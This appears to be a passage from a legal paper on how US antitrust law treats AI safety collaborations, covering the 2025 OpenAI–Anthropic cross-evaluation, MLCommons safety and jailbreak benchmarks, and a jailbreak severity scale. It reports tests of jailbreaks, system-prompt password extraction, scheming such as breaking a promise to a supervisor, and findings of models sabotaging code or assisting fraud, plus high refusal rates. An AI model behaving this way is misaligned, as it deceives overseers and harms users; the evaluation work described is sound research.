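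Joint ownership and licensing are safer. Both the definition and the exception in exclusion (2) allow licensing of the venture's results, but the exception applies only to a venture "formed under a written agreement". Partners who want to license their results therefore need to put the agreement in writing, even if they never file a notification.

The participants can then own the results jointly or, as in the Alignment Project, leave ownership with whoever did the work and give the others a licence. They can probably also refuse licences to outsiders, because the Act's definition of a joint venture lets them work "on a protected and proprietary basis". Wright's list of possible amendments to the 1984 Act included limits on how far a venture could restrict the distribution of its research results, but the current text contains no such limits. A court could still count a refusal to license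 against the venture under the rule of reason. If the leading developers kept an important safety technique from a smaller competitor, they would have trouble explaining how this made AI safer.

The words "protected and proprietary" also cover an ordinary confidentiality clause, under which the partners keep their joint results and each other's secrets private. But a clause that stops a company from publishing its own earlier research restricts the sharing of work done outside the venture, so exclusion (3)(A) applies unless publication would expose the venture's results or a partner's secrets.

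### Techniques a company already owns

Felstead lists the exchange of alignment methods as one form of cooperation. It would spread effective techniques quickly and save labs from repeating each other's work. A clause requiring every member to hand over its best existing safety techniques would be the most direct way to get this benefit, but it falls outside the Act's definition of a joint venture.

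Exclusion (3)(A) covers any agreement "to restrict or require the sale, licensing, or sharing" of things that did not come from the venture. Suppose a developer has a private training method that makes models less likely to deceive their users, and it signs a contract that requires it to share the method with its partners. The exclusion applies because the method is a "process", a word Congress added to this exclusion in 1993, and the developer created it outside the venture. The same is true of a method that the developer later invents independently of the joint work.

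The rule makes some sense for competition, because a company that has to give each new technique to its rivals gains less from inventing one. The result is unfortunate for safety, because members may most need the techniques a competitor has already shown to work.

The exception for preventing misappropriation does not help much, because sharing a secret with more people does not prevent anyone from misusing it. If a developer brings its private method to the study, the exception mainly protects contract terms that forbid the partners to pass the method on or use it in their own products.

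The exception for preventing misappropriation might permit a few narrow duties to disclose. Partners often worry that one of them will later claim a joint discovery as its own earlier invention. A contract could require each company to deposit a dated description of its related methods with an outside lawyer, who would open it only in a dispute. This forces a company to share something from outside the venture, but only as far as necessary to prevent misappropriation. A rule that every partner receives a working copy of every method would not meet that standard.

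Exclusion (3)(A) does not cover voluntary sharing, because it concerns agreements that "restrict or require". The exception refers to information "contributed by" a party, so Congress evidently expected companies to contribute some of their secrets. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools before the joint study, and other developers benefited without a clause requiring the release. A contract clause requiring it would have fallen outside the definition of a joint venture, even with the same tools and the same study.

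A harder case is a contract that requires a company to supply one named, existing method for one experiment. The contract literally requires sharing, and exclusion (3) makes no exception for methods an experiment cannot do without. A court might reply that companies can hardly contribute information to a venture if they cannot agree in advance to do so. The clause is therefore doubtful, and it would be safer for the owner to hand over the method before signing, or for the contract to permit the contribution without requiring it. The drawback is that the partners cannot sue a company that withholds its best technique.

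### Safety research that improves products

A sceptic could argue that alignment research is just product development. Customers want models that follow instructions and do not mislead them, so rivals who study alignment together are improving the products they sell.

This is largely right on the facts. OpenAI says that responsible development needs alignment and safety work that is "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". Laukkonen and colleagues list more reliable instruction-following as an achievement of safety work, and the UK government expects progress on alignment to increase trust in AI and therefore its adoption. The Alignment Project offers investment for "commercial alignment solutions".

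But the definition does not require research to be non-commercial. None of the seven purposes contains such a limit, and purpose (D) is production. The clause on patents and licences would be of little use if the Act protected only research that nobody could profit from. In its findings for the 1993 amendments, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress called "technological innovation and its profitable commercialization" critical to American living standards and competitiveness.

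The objection may even help the developers. Research that makes models both safer and more useful serves the competitive purpose Congress had in mind, which weakens the argument that the Act was not meant for safety work.

Commercial value matters more once a court applies the rule of reason. If customers choose between models partly on reliability, developers compete to offer the most reliable one, and a venture that included all of them could weaken that competition. The Act's definition of a joint venture does not prevent this, because it does not limit the members' combined market share. By contrast, Wright explains that the European exemption for joint research in the 1980s did not apply to competing manufacturers that together held more than 20 per cent of the relevant market.

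Wright's list of possible harms includes slower innovation, the exclusion of competitors and "spillover effects", in which cooperation on research leads to cooperation elsewhere. The risk would be greatest if the leading developers moved all their alignment work into one joint laboratory and stopped competing to do it better. A fund like the Alignment Project poses less risk because OpenAI and Anthropic continue their own research while dozens of outside teams try different ideas.

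## Testing each other's models: the OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond paying for the same research and each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. The tests easily fit the Act's definition of a joint venture, but the access they required is harder to fit because each company was letting a competitor use a commercial product.

### What each company tested

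OpenAI (2025) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with four of its own: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already on the market. OpenAI's researchers used Anthropic's public API, the paid interface through which software developers use Claude. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI looked at four kinds of behaviour:

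| Behaviour | One of the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the right instructions | Researchers hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of errors by the automatic grader |
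| Avoiding hallucinations (false statements of fact) | Factual questions without web access | The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more errors |
| Scheming (deceiving users or supervisors) | 13 simulated tasks, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, with almost no difference between the two companies overall |

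In one scheming task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and the researchers checked whether it broke the promise when the tool would have helped. OpenAI warned against using such results to rank the models, because it and the outside evaluator Apollo Research had developed almost all of these tasks by looking for situations in which OpenAI's smaller models misbehaved.

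Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in its own simulated scenarios for sabotage, self-preservation, cooperation with misuse, and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong), according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reported no egregious misalignment in any model. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, mainly because they were more willing to help with harmful requests. Techzine gives detailed instructions for making drugs as an example.

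The companies published their results at the same time, in August 2025. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities, but that some tests, such as those on whistleblowing, covered areas it did not focus on.

### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a second exchange, but neither appears to have published results from one by early December 2026. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* described the idea as a possible answer to fears among OpenAI's employees and others about the dangers of its technology.

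Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working on safety measures with Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic. A Chinese account of the same news, IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), adds that the talks had gone on for weeks and that OpenAI thought they needed no special antitrust exemption. OpenAI is probably right about mutual testing, but its claim is much harder to defend if the talks turn to when each company may release a model.

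A company can also test a competitor's public model without the competitor's help. Anthropic staff have done this in their work on "agentic misalignment", harmful behaviour by models that act on their own. Their 2025 report covered models from across the industry, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added cases of frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A developer that tests a rival's model alone has no joint venture with that rival and little need for one, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only where there is an agreement.

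### Whether an AI model is one of the Act's "models"

The 2025 tests were experiments, so purpose (A) covers them, as it covers most alignment research. Felstead relies instead on purpose (C), quoting it as including "the experimental production and testing of models". But the statute's list continues with "prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes", which makes it less likely that Congress meant "models" to include anything like Claude.

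Courts usually give a statute's words the meaning they had when Congress passed it, but they can apply those words to things invented later. In 1984, engineers used "model" to mean a trial version or scale copy of something a company might build. Scientists also used it to mean a set of equations that simulates some part of the world, such as the weather. A language model is a model in the second sense, since it is a very large set of equations fitted to text.

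The engineer's meaning of "models" fits the list better. Claude Opus 4 was a finished product, not a prototype for a later one. A developer that relied only on the word "models" would therefore have a weak argument that the Act covers testing a finished system, although an unfinished system might count as a prototype.

The developers do not have to rely on that word, because "including" introduces examples, so purpose (C) can cover testing of things not on the list. Software could also count as "equipment" or a "process".

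### Whether a product on sale can be part of an experiment

The opening words of purpose (C) matter more than its examples. They require the partners to extend scientific or technical findings "into practical application for experimental and demonstration purposes". That wording may seem odd when applied to a product that customers have been using for months.

However, the new application in these experiments was often the test itself. OpenAI took its main jailbreak test from published research, turned general concerns about deceptive AI into 13 working simulations, and tried both on Claude. A battery laboratory is likewise running an experiment when it tries a new heat sensor on a shop-bought cell. Purpose (C) does not require the thing under test to be unfinished, and companies often buy the "equipment" and "materials" they use in experiments.

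It is doubtful whether purpose (C) would cover routine checks. If Anthropic asked OpenAI to run the same standard test on every new version of Claude, simply to confirm that it was good enough to sell, that would look more like quality control than an experiment or a demonstration. Purpose (A) would probably still cover it, because it includes the "systematic study" of "observable facts". The 2025 exercise was far from quality control. OpenAI wanted to know what kinds of troubling behaviour the models would attempt, and did not try to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

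### Testing in connection with production

Purpose (E) covers testing only in connection with production "by such venture", and Anthropic and OpenAI made Claude and o3 separately. It would apply if the two companies trained a model together and then tested it. Felstead suggests something similar, a jointly built model for use in safety evaluations.

A plaintiff might argue, unconvincingly, that by mentioning testing of the venture's own products in (E), Congress meant to leave out testing of each member's products. It would be strange if the 1993 expansion of the Act had excluded, without saying so, experiments that (A), (B) and (C) already covered.

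### Exchanging the results

A model's behavior in a safety test is research information, even if its owner sells the model. The exercise therefore fits purpose (F) as well as (A), subject to the limits in exclusions (1) and (5).

Publishing their findings also helps OpenAI and Anthropic under the rule of reason. Customers and smaller developers could read the published findings too, so neither company gained a private advantage from them.

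Each company ended up with unflattering evidence about a competitor's product, and both might want a contract term promising not to use it in advertising. That promise would restrict a party's marketing, so exclusion (2) would put it outside the definition of a joint venture, even if it made the cooperation easier. The companies could leave the term out and rely on each other's good sense, or publish everything, as they did in 2025.

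### Whether access counts as "provision"

Exclusion (2), read literally, covers access to Claude just as it covers the battery maker's loan of a cell. Anthropic provides Claude as a service, so letting OpenAI's researchers use it was arguably conduct "otherwise involving" the "provision" of a service by a party.

The exception for "distribution among the parties" supports the literal reading, as does a broad dictionary definition. Congress would not have needed the exception if it thought that supplying a partner could never count as distribution. The exception covers only the venture's own output, so a plaintiff could fairly conclude that supplying a partner with anything else is excluded.

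The plaintiff could add that the exercise involved more than an ordinary purchase. OpenAI could have opened a normal account and paid the normal price, but the companies relaxed safeguards for each other, so each gave a competitor a special service.

There are several answers to this, and together they are stronger.

The exception for "distribution among the parties" has a purpose even if exclusion (2) covers only commercial supply. Suppose two battery makers build a joint factory and agree that each will take and sell half the cells. Their agreement controls how the cells reach the market, so they need the exception. OpenAI's testers were not going to resell Claude, and nobody else's supply depended on their access.

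The history of the wording also suggests that it refers to commercial supply. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress added "distribution" and "provision" to "marketing" in the same 1993 law that let ventures produce services. A company distributes goods and provides services to its customers, so "provision" was a natural word to add for services. Nothing in the change suggests that Congress wanted to stop partners from giving each other something to test.

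Exclusion (3) would also make less sense on the literal reading. Its exception for preventing misappropriation would let Anthropic give OpenAI access to Claude for testing on the condition that OpenAI not share that access. Congress would have had little reason to allow such a condition if exclusion (2) already excluded the access itself.

The weak point in the narrower reading is the word "involving", which must add something to "restricting" and "requiring". Under that reading, it still covers competitors who cooperate on sales without restricting or requiring anything. Two developers might share a sales team or advertise their models together, while each stays free to sell on its own. Those arrangements involve marketing in a way that a safety test does not.

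A court should therefore prefer the contextual reading and treat model access for testing as part of the joint venture. But the text supports both readings and no court has chosen between them, so it is doubtful whether model access qualifies. The tests and the exchange of results plainly do.

If a court adopted the literal reading, only the access would fall under ordinary antitrust law. A plaintiff would still have to show that letting a competitor test a model had harmed competition, which would be difficult if anyone could already buy the model.

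### Terms of access

The safest way for the companies to reduce the doubt is for each to buy access through the other's public API at the usual price, since the sale is then separate from the joint research. When the tests need relaxed safeguards, this works less well, and a short contract should limit the access to named researchers and the agreed tests.

A contract for the joint research would also bring the work under section 4302. OpenAI mentions no such contract in its description of the arrangements. The standard terms of an API account are a contract, but one for buying a service.

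Developers also worry that a tester will use the access to improve its own products. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in August 2025 because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. A contract for joint testing could forbid such use, but because that term restricts the tester's other research and development, it has to meet the misappropriation standard in exclusion (3). A ban on using Claude's private test data to train a competing model would probably meet that standard, but a ban on building any competing model would not.

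### If the model is unreleased

Safety testers would often prefer to test a model before its release, while its owner can still fix it. The 2025 exercise included no unreleased models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Felstead also expects deeper cooperation on unreleased models to face more antitrust uncertainty.

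An unreleased model fits the listed purposes better than a released one. It is close to a prototype, which purpose (C) mentions, and the tests are still experiments under (A). The developers' argument about exclusion (2) is also slightly easier, because the owner is not yet marketing or providing the model to anyone. The tests clearly qualify, but access remains doubtful for the same reason as before.

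Exclusion (6) raises a second textual problem because it covers conduct "otherwise involving" production outside the venture. A plaintiff could argue that testing an unfinished model is part of producing it. The neighbouring exclusions again support a narrower reading. Exclusion (5) lets competitors exchange information about their separate production when the venture reasonably requires it, and that permission would have little effect if (6) removed everything connected with production.

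A model's owner must remain free to decide what to do with the test results. A contract that required Anthropic to retrain any model that failed OpenAI's tests would be "requiring" production outside the venture, and exclusion (6) would apply. Anthropic could still choose to retrain the model after reading OpenAI's report.

The bigger risk comes later in the case, under the rule of reason. A developer that tests a competitor's next model learns how good it is months before customers do. If that model is weak, the tester may spend less on its own next model or launch it later. Customers would then have a plausible complaint even if every test was about safety.

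### If access reveals a launch date

An email giving a model's planned launch date is outside the definition under exclusion (1), because researchers can test the model without knowing the date.

Access to an unreleased model may itself reveal its release date. If Anthropic sends OpenAI a nearly finished model and asks for results within two weeks, OpenAI can guess that a launch is close. Felstead lists projected release dates among the commercially sensitive details that could soften competition, and notes that a competitor might infer such details just from having the model.

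This case is doubtful. The developers could argue that handing over a model is not the same as exchanging information about its launch. They could also argue that hinting at the launch date is unavoidable, since a safety test may be useful only on a nearly finished version. The second argument works only if they could not easily have hidden the date. A fixed testing schedule, such as one round every three months, would reveal much less than a request before each launch. The companies could also separate the testers from colleagues who set prices and plan products.

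### If an outside tester replaces the rival

Developers could hire an independent organisation to test both companies' models. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are already expanding their work with outside evaluators, although questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Six companies, including these two, have also promised the White House to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

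If the two developers and the tester sign one contract for joint experiments and shared findings, the work plainly qualifies under purposes (A) and (F). The partners in a joint venture do not have to be competitors, so the tester can be a party too.

Using an outside tester largely solves the problem of sharing launch dates. Exclusions (1) and (5) apply to exchanges "among competitors", and an independent tester does not compete with the developers. Anthropic can tell the tester when a model will launch or how it was trained, as long as the tester does not pass this on to OpenAI. The contract should let the tester report safety findings to both companies and require it to keep everything else confidential.

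Some doubt about access remains. Exclusion (2) refers to "provision" by a party and does not mention competitors, so read literally, it would cover a model that Anthropic supplies to the tester. But that reading is even less natural when the tester sells no models of its own.

If two developers hire the same tester under separate contracts, each contract can be a joint venture between the tester and the developer that signed it. Neither contract protects an understanding between the developers, but if they have no such understanding, they have little to protect. A plaintiff would look for evidence that they were using the tester to pass messages to each other.

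Whether shared testing qualifies under the Act depends more on the tester's powers than on its independence. In the "mutual auditor" proposal that Felstead discusses, developers would hire a common auditor and promise to pause certain work if any company's model failed its tests. The Act would cover the testing but not the promise to pause. The same distinction would apply to the new safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch by early 2027, which The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes as free of government oversight. The body could be a shared outside tester if it only tested models, but exclusion (2) would apply if it decided when its members could release them.

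### If the US government does the testing

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested frontier models since it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that in May 2026 the center made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the two older ones. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

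An agreement between the center and one developer probably falls outside the definition, because a joint venture needs "two or more persons". The Act uses the definition of "person" in the Clayton Act, another antitrust law, which includes corporations and associations but does not mention the federal government. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that the United States was not a "person" under similar wording in the Sherman Act.

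This makes little practical difference, because the developer has not agreed to anything with a competitor, so a plaintiff would have almost nothing in the agreement to attack. But if two developers sign a joint research contract and the center takes part, the developers are the two persons the Act requires, and their experiments plainly qualify whether or not the government counts as a third.

The law may treat foreign governments differently from the US government. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that a foreign government could be a "person" entitled to sue under the Clayton Act. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 as part of its continuing work with Anthropic. If a court applied the 1978 ruling to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the institute and Anthropic could have a joint venture under that Act, even though Anthropic could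 not have one with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation alone.

Government involvement does not turn an agreement between rivals into research. In September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A company that follows such a request on its own has made no agreement with a competitor. If the two companies promised each other to withhold their models until the American tests were over, exclusion (2) would apply, because the promise would restrict what each provides. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published the text when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check whether it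 included a request for such a promise.

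## Building shared safety benchmarks: MLCommons

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own tests in 2025, so their results are hard to compare with each other or anyone else's. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, builds benchmarks that test every model with the same questions. It has notified the government of its work under the Act since 2020. Most of that work is plainly research, but a promise among members not to sell models that scored badly would not be.

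### How AILuminate works

AILuminate is MLCommons' family of safety and security benchmarks for generative AI. The consortium's AI Risk and Reliability working group runs the project, and *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as open. MLCommons invites outsiders to join its working groups and holds meetings at two times to suit different time zones.

MLCommons says its main benchmark, Safety v1.0, tests chatbots for twelve kinds of hazard. These include physical hazards such as help with violent crime, non-physical hazards such as defamation, and hazards that depend on context, such as unqualified medical advice. The benchmark has over 24,000 prompts per language that imitate hazardous situations. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half private for the official test, which makes it harder to train a model on the questions.

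In the official test, the chatbot answers each prompt separately. A set of AI models, fine-tuned by the working group from open safety evaluators, then checks whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. Because each exchange is a single prompt and answer, the benchmark leaves out hazards that take longer to appear, such as bias.

The grade depends mostly on how the chatbot compares with a reference system. Suppose the reference system gives 120 bad answers to 12,000 private prompts, which is 1%. The grades would then work out as follows:

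| Grade | Standard | Bad answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of all answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's number | 12 to 59 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 60 to 180 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 181 to 360 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 360 |

A "Good" chatbot is therefore about as safe as the reference system, however safe that is. For the English and French systems it tests, MLCommons publishes an overall grade and a grade for each hazard.

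A newer benchmark measures how much worse a system behaves when someone tries to jailbreak it. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results without naming the systems. Three received a safety grade of Very Good. None received Excellent, which was also true of Safety v1.0. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in early 2026 and had reached version 0.7 by mid-February. It was also working on tests for AI agents and for systems that handle images, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

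### What the notification covers

MLCommons filed its original notification on September 15, 2020, and the Federal Register published the notice two weeks later. The notice lists 46 members, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Nvidia, Alibaba and Harvard University. OpenAI is not among them, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

The central purpose in the notice is "collaborative research and development in connection with the measurement and validation of machine learning", which fits the Act's list well. Measuring how a model behaves is the systematic study of observable facts, purpose (A). Developing better ways to measure it fits purpose (B), and trying them on real systems fits (C). MLCommons also planned to publish its findings, and collecting and analysing research information is purpose (F).

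The notice ends with a catch-all for any other activity the board approves. This adds very little, because board approval cannot bring an excluded activity within the statutory definition. The limit on damages also depends on what the venture disclosed, and a court may doubt that a catch-all discloses anything.

The notice does not mention safety. A plaintiff could point out that most founding members made chips or computers and that MLCommons was then known for measuring how fast hardware runs AI models. Someone reading the notice in 2020 might not have expected MLCommons to produce a benchmark covering violent crime and defamation.

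The notice is better read as covering safety benchmarks as well as speed. Counting a chatbot's harmful answers is a way of measuring machine learning, and the notice also lists increasing AI's "positive impact" on society as an aim. MLCommons seems to agree, since it had already released AILuminate when a Federal Register (2025) notice reported changes in membership but none in the group's planned activity.

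MLCommons could remove the remaining doubt by adding one sentence about safety and security benchmarks to the next update it files. It files updates regularly, most recently on January 29, 2026, according to PRIA's *MLCommons Adds Worldwide Tech Pals, Bids Some Farewell*. Developers also have reason to check that they are on the membership list, because a notification has to identify the venture's parties. A company that sends its researchers to working groups without joining MLCommons would therefore have a weaker claim to the limit on damages.

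### Designing the test

Designing a safety benchmark under a contract plainly qualifies as a joint venture. The members decide what counts as a hazard, write prompts and check whether the automatic graders agree with human judgement. This work is analysis and experimentation under purpose (A). If the finished benchmark counts as a product, purpose (D) covers making it.

The private prompts do not cause a problem either. MLCommons could require members to promise not to train their models on those prompts. A leaked test is worth very little, so the promise should meet the misappropriation standard in exclusion (3).

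Members may still try to design a test that favors them. A company whose chatbot gives poor medical advice might argue for dropping that category, and all the members would get better grades if they chose a less safe reference system. None of the exclusions covers a biased test, so the design work would remain a joint venture. A court would consider the bias later, under the rule of reason.

### Running it on members' models

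Running the benchmark is also experimentation, so it plainly qualifies. The doubt about access that affected the OpenAI and Anthropic exercise matters less here because MLCommons tested publicly available systems, and its policy for the jailbreak benchmark was to focus on models with downloadable weights. If MLCommons downloads a model or buys access on the usual terms, the developer does not have to provide anything special to the venture.

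The doubt returns when a member gives MLCommons an unreleased model or switches off some safeguards. The venture also may not be able to require every member to submit its models. Read literally, exclusion (2) would cover such a rule as "requiring" provision. If "provision" means only commercial supply, the rule would instead fall under exclusion (8), and the members could argue that a benchmark needs models to test. They can avoid the argument by making submission voluntary.

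### Publishing the scores

Publishing grades qualifies as part of the research. MLCommons said in 2020 that it would publish its results, and purpose (F) covers the collection and analysis that produce them.

Exclusion (2) concerns marketing "by any person who is a party" to the venture. A plaintiff might argue that grades are a form of marketing, since MLCommons says that its benchmarks inform purchasers, and a developer with a Very Good chatbot will probably advertise its grade. But if the developer decides to do so by itself, the venture has not restricted or required anything. A rule about how members may use their grades in advertisements would restrict marketing and so fall outside the definition, even if the rule were sensible, such as a ban on quoting one good category and hiding the other eleven.

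A venture can withhold the names of the systems it tests, as MLCommons did with its early jailbreak results, without triggering an exclusion, because this is a decision about the venture's own findings. But customers cannot use anonymous grades to choose a safer product, so the venture would have fewer benefits to point to under the rule of reason. If the members also promised not to tell customers how their own systems scored, exclusion (2) would apply to that promise.

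### Requiring a passing score before sale

If the venture's members agree to release only models that pass, such as chatbots graded Good or higher, exclusion (2) puts that agreement outside the definition, even if it makes people safer. The design, testing and publication would still qualify.

It matters who sets the pass mark, because a developer or buyer can set its own without an agreement between competitors. For example, a developer can decide not to release anything rated below Good, and a hospital can refuse to buy anything rated below Very Good. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* suggests that organisations use their results to set their own targets.

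There are also practical reasons to be wary of a binding pass mark. If the mark had been "Excellent", none of the systems in the first AILuminate results could have gone on sale. A lower mark would depend on the reference system, so whoever chose that system could make the mark harder or easier for a smaller competitor to meet. MLCommons warned that the automatic graders in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark made too many errors for high-stakes decisions. If one of those errors blocked a product launch, the developer would have an obvious complaint, and the members would have trouble defending the rule as reasonable.

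### The standards route

The Act protects "standards development activity" as well as joint ventures. Section 4301(a)(7) defines it as action by a standards development organization to develop, revise, interpret or otherwise maintain a voluntary consensus standard. The definition also covers conformity assessment, which means using the standard to check whether a product meets it. A benchmark could be such a standard, since test methods are a common kind of technical standard.

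Only some organisations qualify. Under section 4301(a)(8), their procedures must have five attributes, consistent with a 1998 government circular on standards. In findings reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, Congress explained what such procedures provide:

- **Openness:** Everyone known to be affected gets notice, a chance to take part, and access to essential information about the standard.
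- **Balance of interests:** No single group dominates.
- **Due process:** People can state a position and have the organisation consider it.
- **An appeals process:** They can appeal against a decision that goes against them.
- **Consensus:** The participants reach substantial agreement on all material points after considering everyone's views and objections.

MLCommons has some of these attributes. Its working groups are open, it seeks out researchers, policymakers and civil society as well as companies, and it describes the jailbreak benchmark as "consensus-driven". To qualify, it would also have to show that a dissatisfied participant can appeal, and that AI companies do not dominate.

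The private prompts complicate this route. A smaller developer that cannot see half the test could argue that it lacks access to essential information. MLCommons could answer that the standard consists of the hazard categories and the grading rules, which are public, and that the test would not work if developers could see all the prompts in advance. This is a good answer, but a court might not accept it.

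The bigger drawback is that the standards route does not protect the companies. The definition of a standards development organization excludes "the parties participating" in it. If OpenAI and Google staff help a qualifying body write a safety standard, the body is judged under the rule of reason and can limit its damages, but OpenAI and Google get neither protection. Congress added that the 2004 amendments do not change how antitrust law treats participants.

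Congress did this because it found that standards organizations do not stand to benefit from antitrust violations in their work, yet risk being sued alongside companies that might. In 1982, the Supreme Court held such an organization liable in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, after a competitor's employee used a position on one of its committees to cast doubt on the safety of Hydrolevel's boiler device. A developer with a seat on a benchmark committee could similarly try to cast doubt on the safety of a rival's model.

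Companies can still claim protection as members of a joint venture, since section 4301(a)(8) excludes them only from the definition of a standards organization. MLCommons' original notice follows this route, because it lists the members and calls the group a "Joint Venture". But combining this route with standards-organization status may be risky. Section 4303's limit on damages does not change the liability of a company that takes part in an unlawful standards activity and is likely to benefit directly from it. A plaintiff could argue that once MLCommons counts as a standards organization, its members face triple damages for work on the standard, even though they had filed notice as a joint venture.

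The standards route has a shorter list of exclusions. Section 4301(c) excludes the exchange of commercial information that the standard does not reasonably require, the division of markets, and agreements that set or restrain prices. It has no equivalent of exclusion (2) or (6). A qualifying body could therefore write a voluntary standard recommending that chatbots get at least a Good grade before release, and could certify the ones that do. But if the developers promised each other to follow it, neither route would protect their promise.

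### A closed group of frontier developers

The Frontier Model Forum is a closed group whose six members, as of June 2026, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If they wrote a safety standard among themselves, the Forum would probably fail the openness test, because smaller developers and customers could not take part in the decision. It would also fail the balance test, because all six members develop AI. Unanimous agreement among them would not be the kind of consensus Congress described, and outsiders would have no right to appeal.

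The Forum would do better to give its draft to an independent standards body where the six companies are a minority. Publishing the draft for comment would not be enough if the companies still made every decision.

The same closed group could still qualify as a joint venture, because that definition does not require openness, balance or appeals. Six competitors can design a benchmark in private and qualify under purpose (A), as long as they have a contract. This is strange for a safety standard, because the more closed process protects the companies better. An open process would still help them under the rule of reason, since it is harder to accuse a group of excluding competitors who had a vote.

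### Rating the severity of jailbreaks

Both routes are relevant to a 2026 attempt to create a common scale for jailbreak severity. In June, Amazon reported a jailbreak problem with an Anthropic model, and the US government eventually imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that industry and government had no shared view of how severe a jailbreak had to be to raise an alarm. One person familiar with the dispute thought a common scale might have prevented the controls.

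When its Fable 5 model returned in July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
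- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find out about it

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. This would have been serious then, but today it would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. Reviewers can raise the final level if the formula underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

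According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, are working on the scale with Anthropic. The government also gave Anthropic feedback. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum then proposed its own rating system in November. The system is modelled on CVSS, the scale security experts use for ordinary software flaws, and grades a jailbreak's capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria, which is unsurprising because Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum.

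The companies have therefore proposed a common vocabulary, which is much less than a common policy. Anthropic called its version an early draft that it hoped to turn into an agreed standard. The draft does not set a deadline for fixing a jailbreak or require anyone to withdraw a model.

As a joint venture, the work is like designing a benchmark. Defining the levels and testing them on past jailbreaks is systematic study, which is purpose (A), and comparing the results is purpose (F). The work plainly qualifies, although Anthropic's post does not mention the contract that the companies would need for the Act's protection. The draft measures capability gain against tools that are already available, so competitors do not need to tell each other what their unreleased models can do.

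The exclusions would apply if the companies agreed on how to respond to a score. Suppose they promised to withdraw any model with a CJS-4 jailbreak until its developer fixed the problem. That promise would restrict each company's provision of its model, as a pass mark would. A government that used the same scale to decide when to intervene would not create an agreement between competitors. Each developer could also decide on its own response, although a plaintiff might suspect a secret understanding if they all chose the same one.

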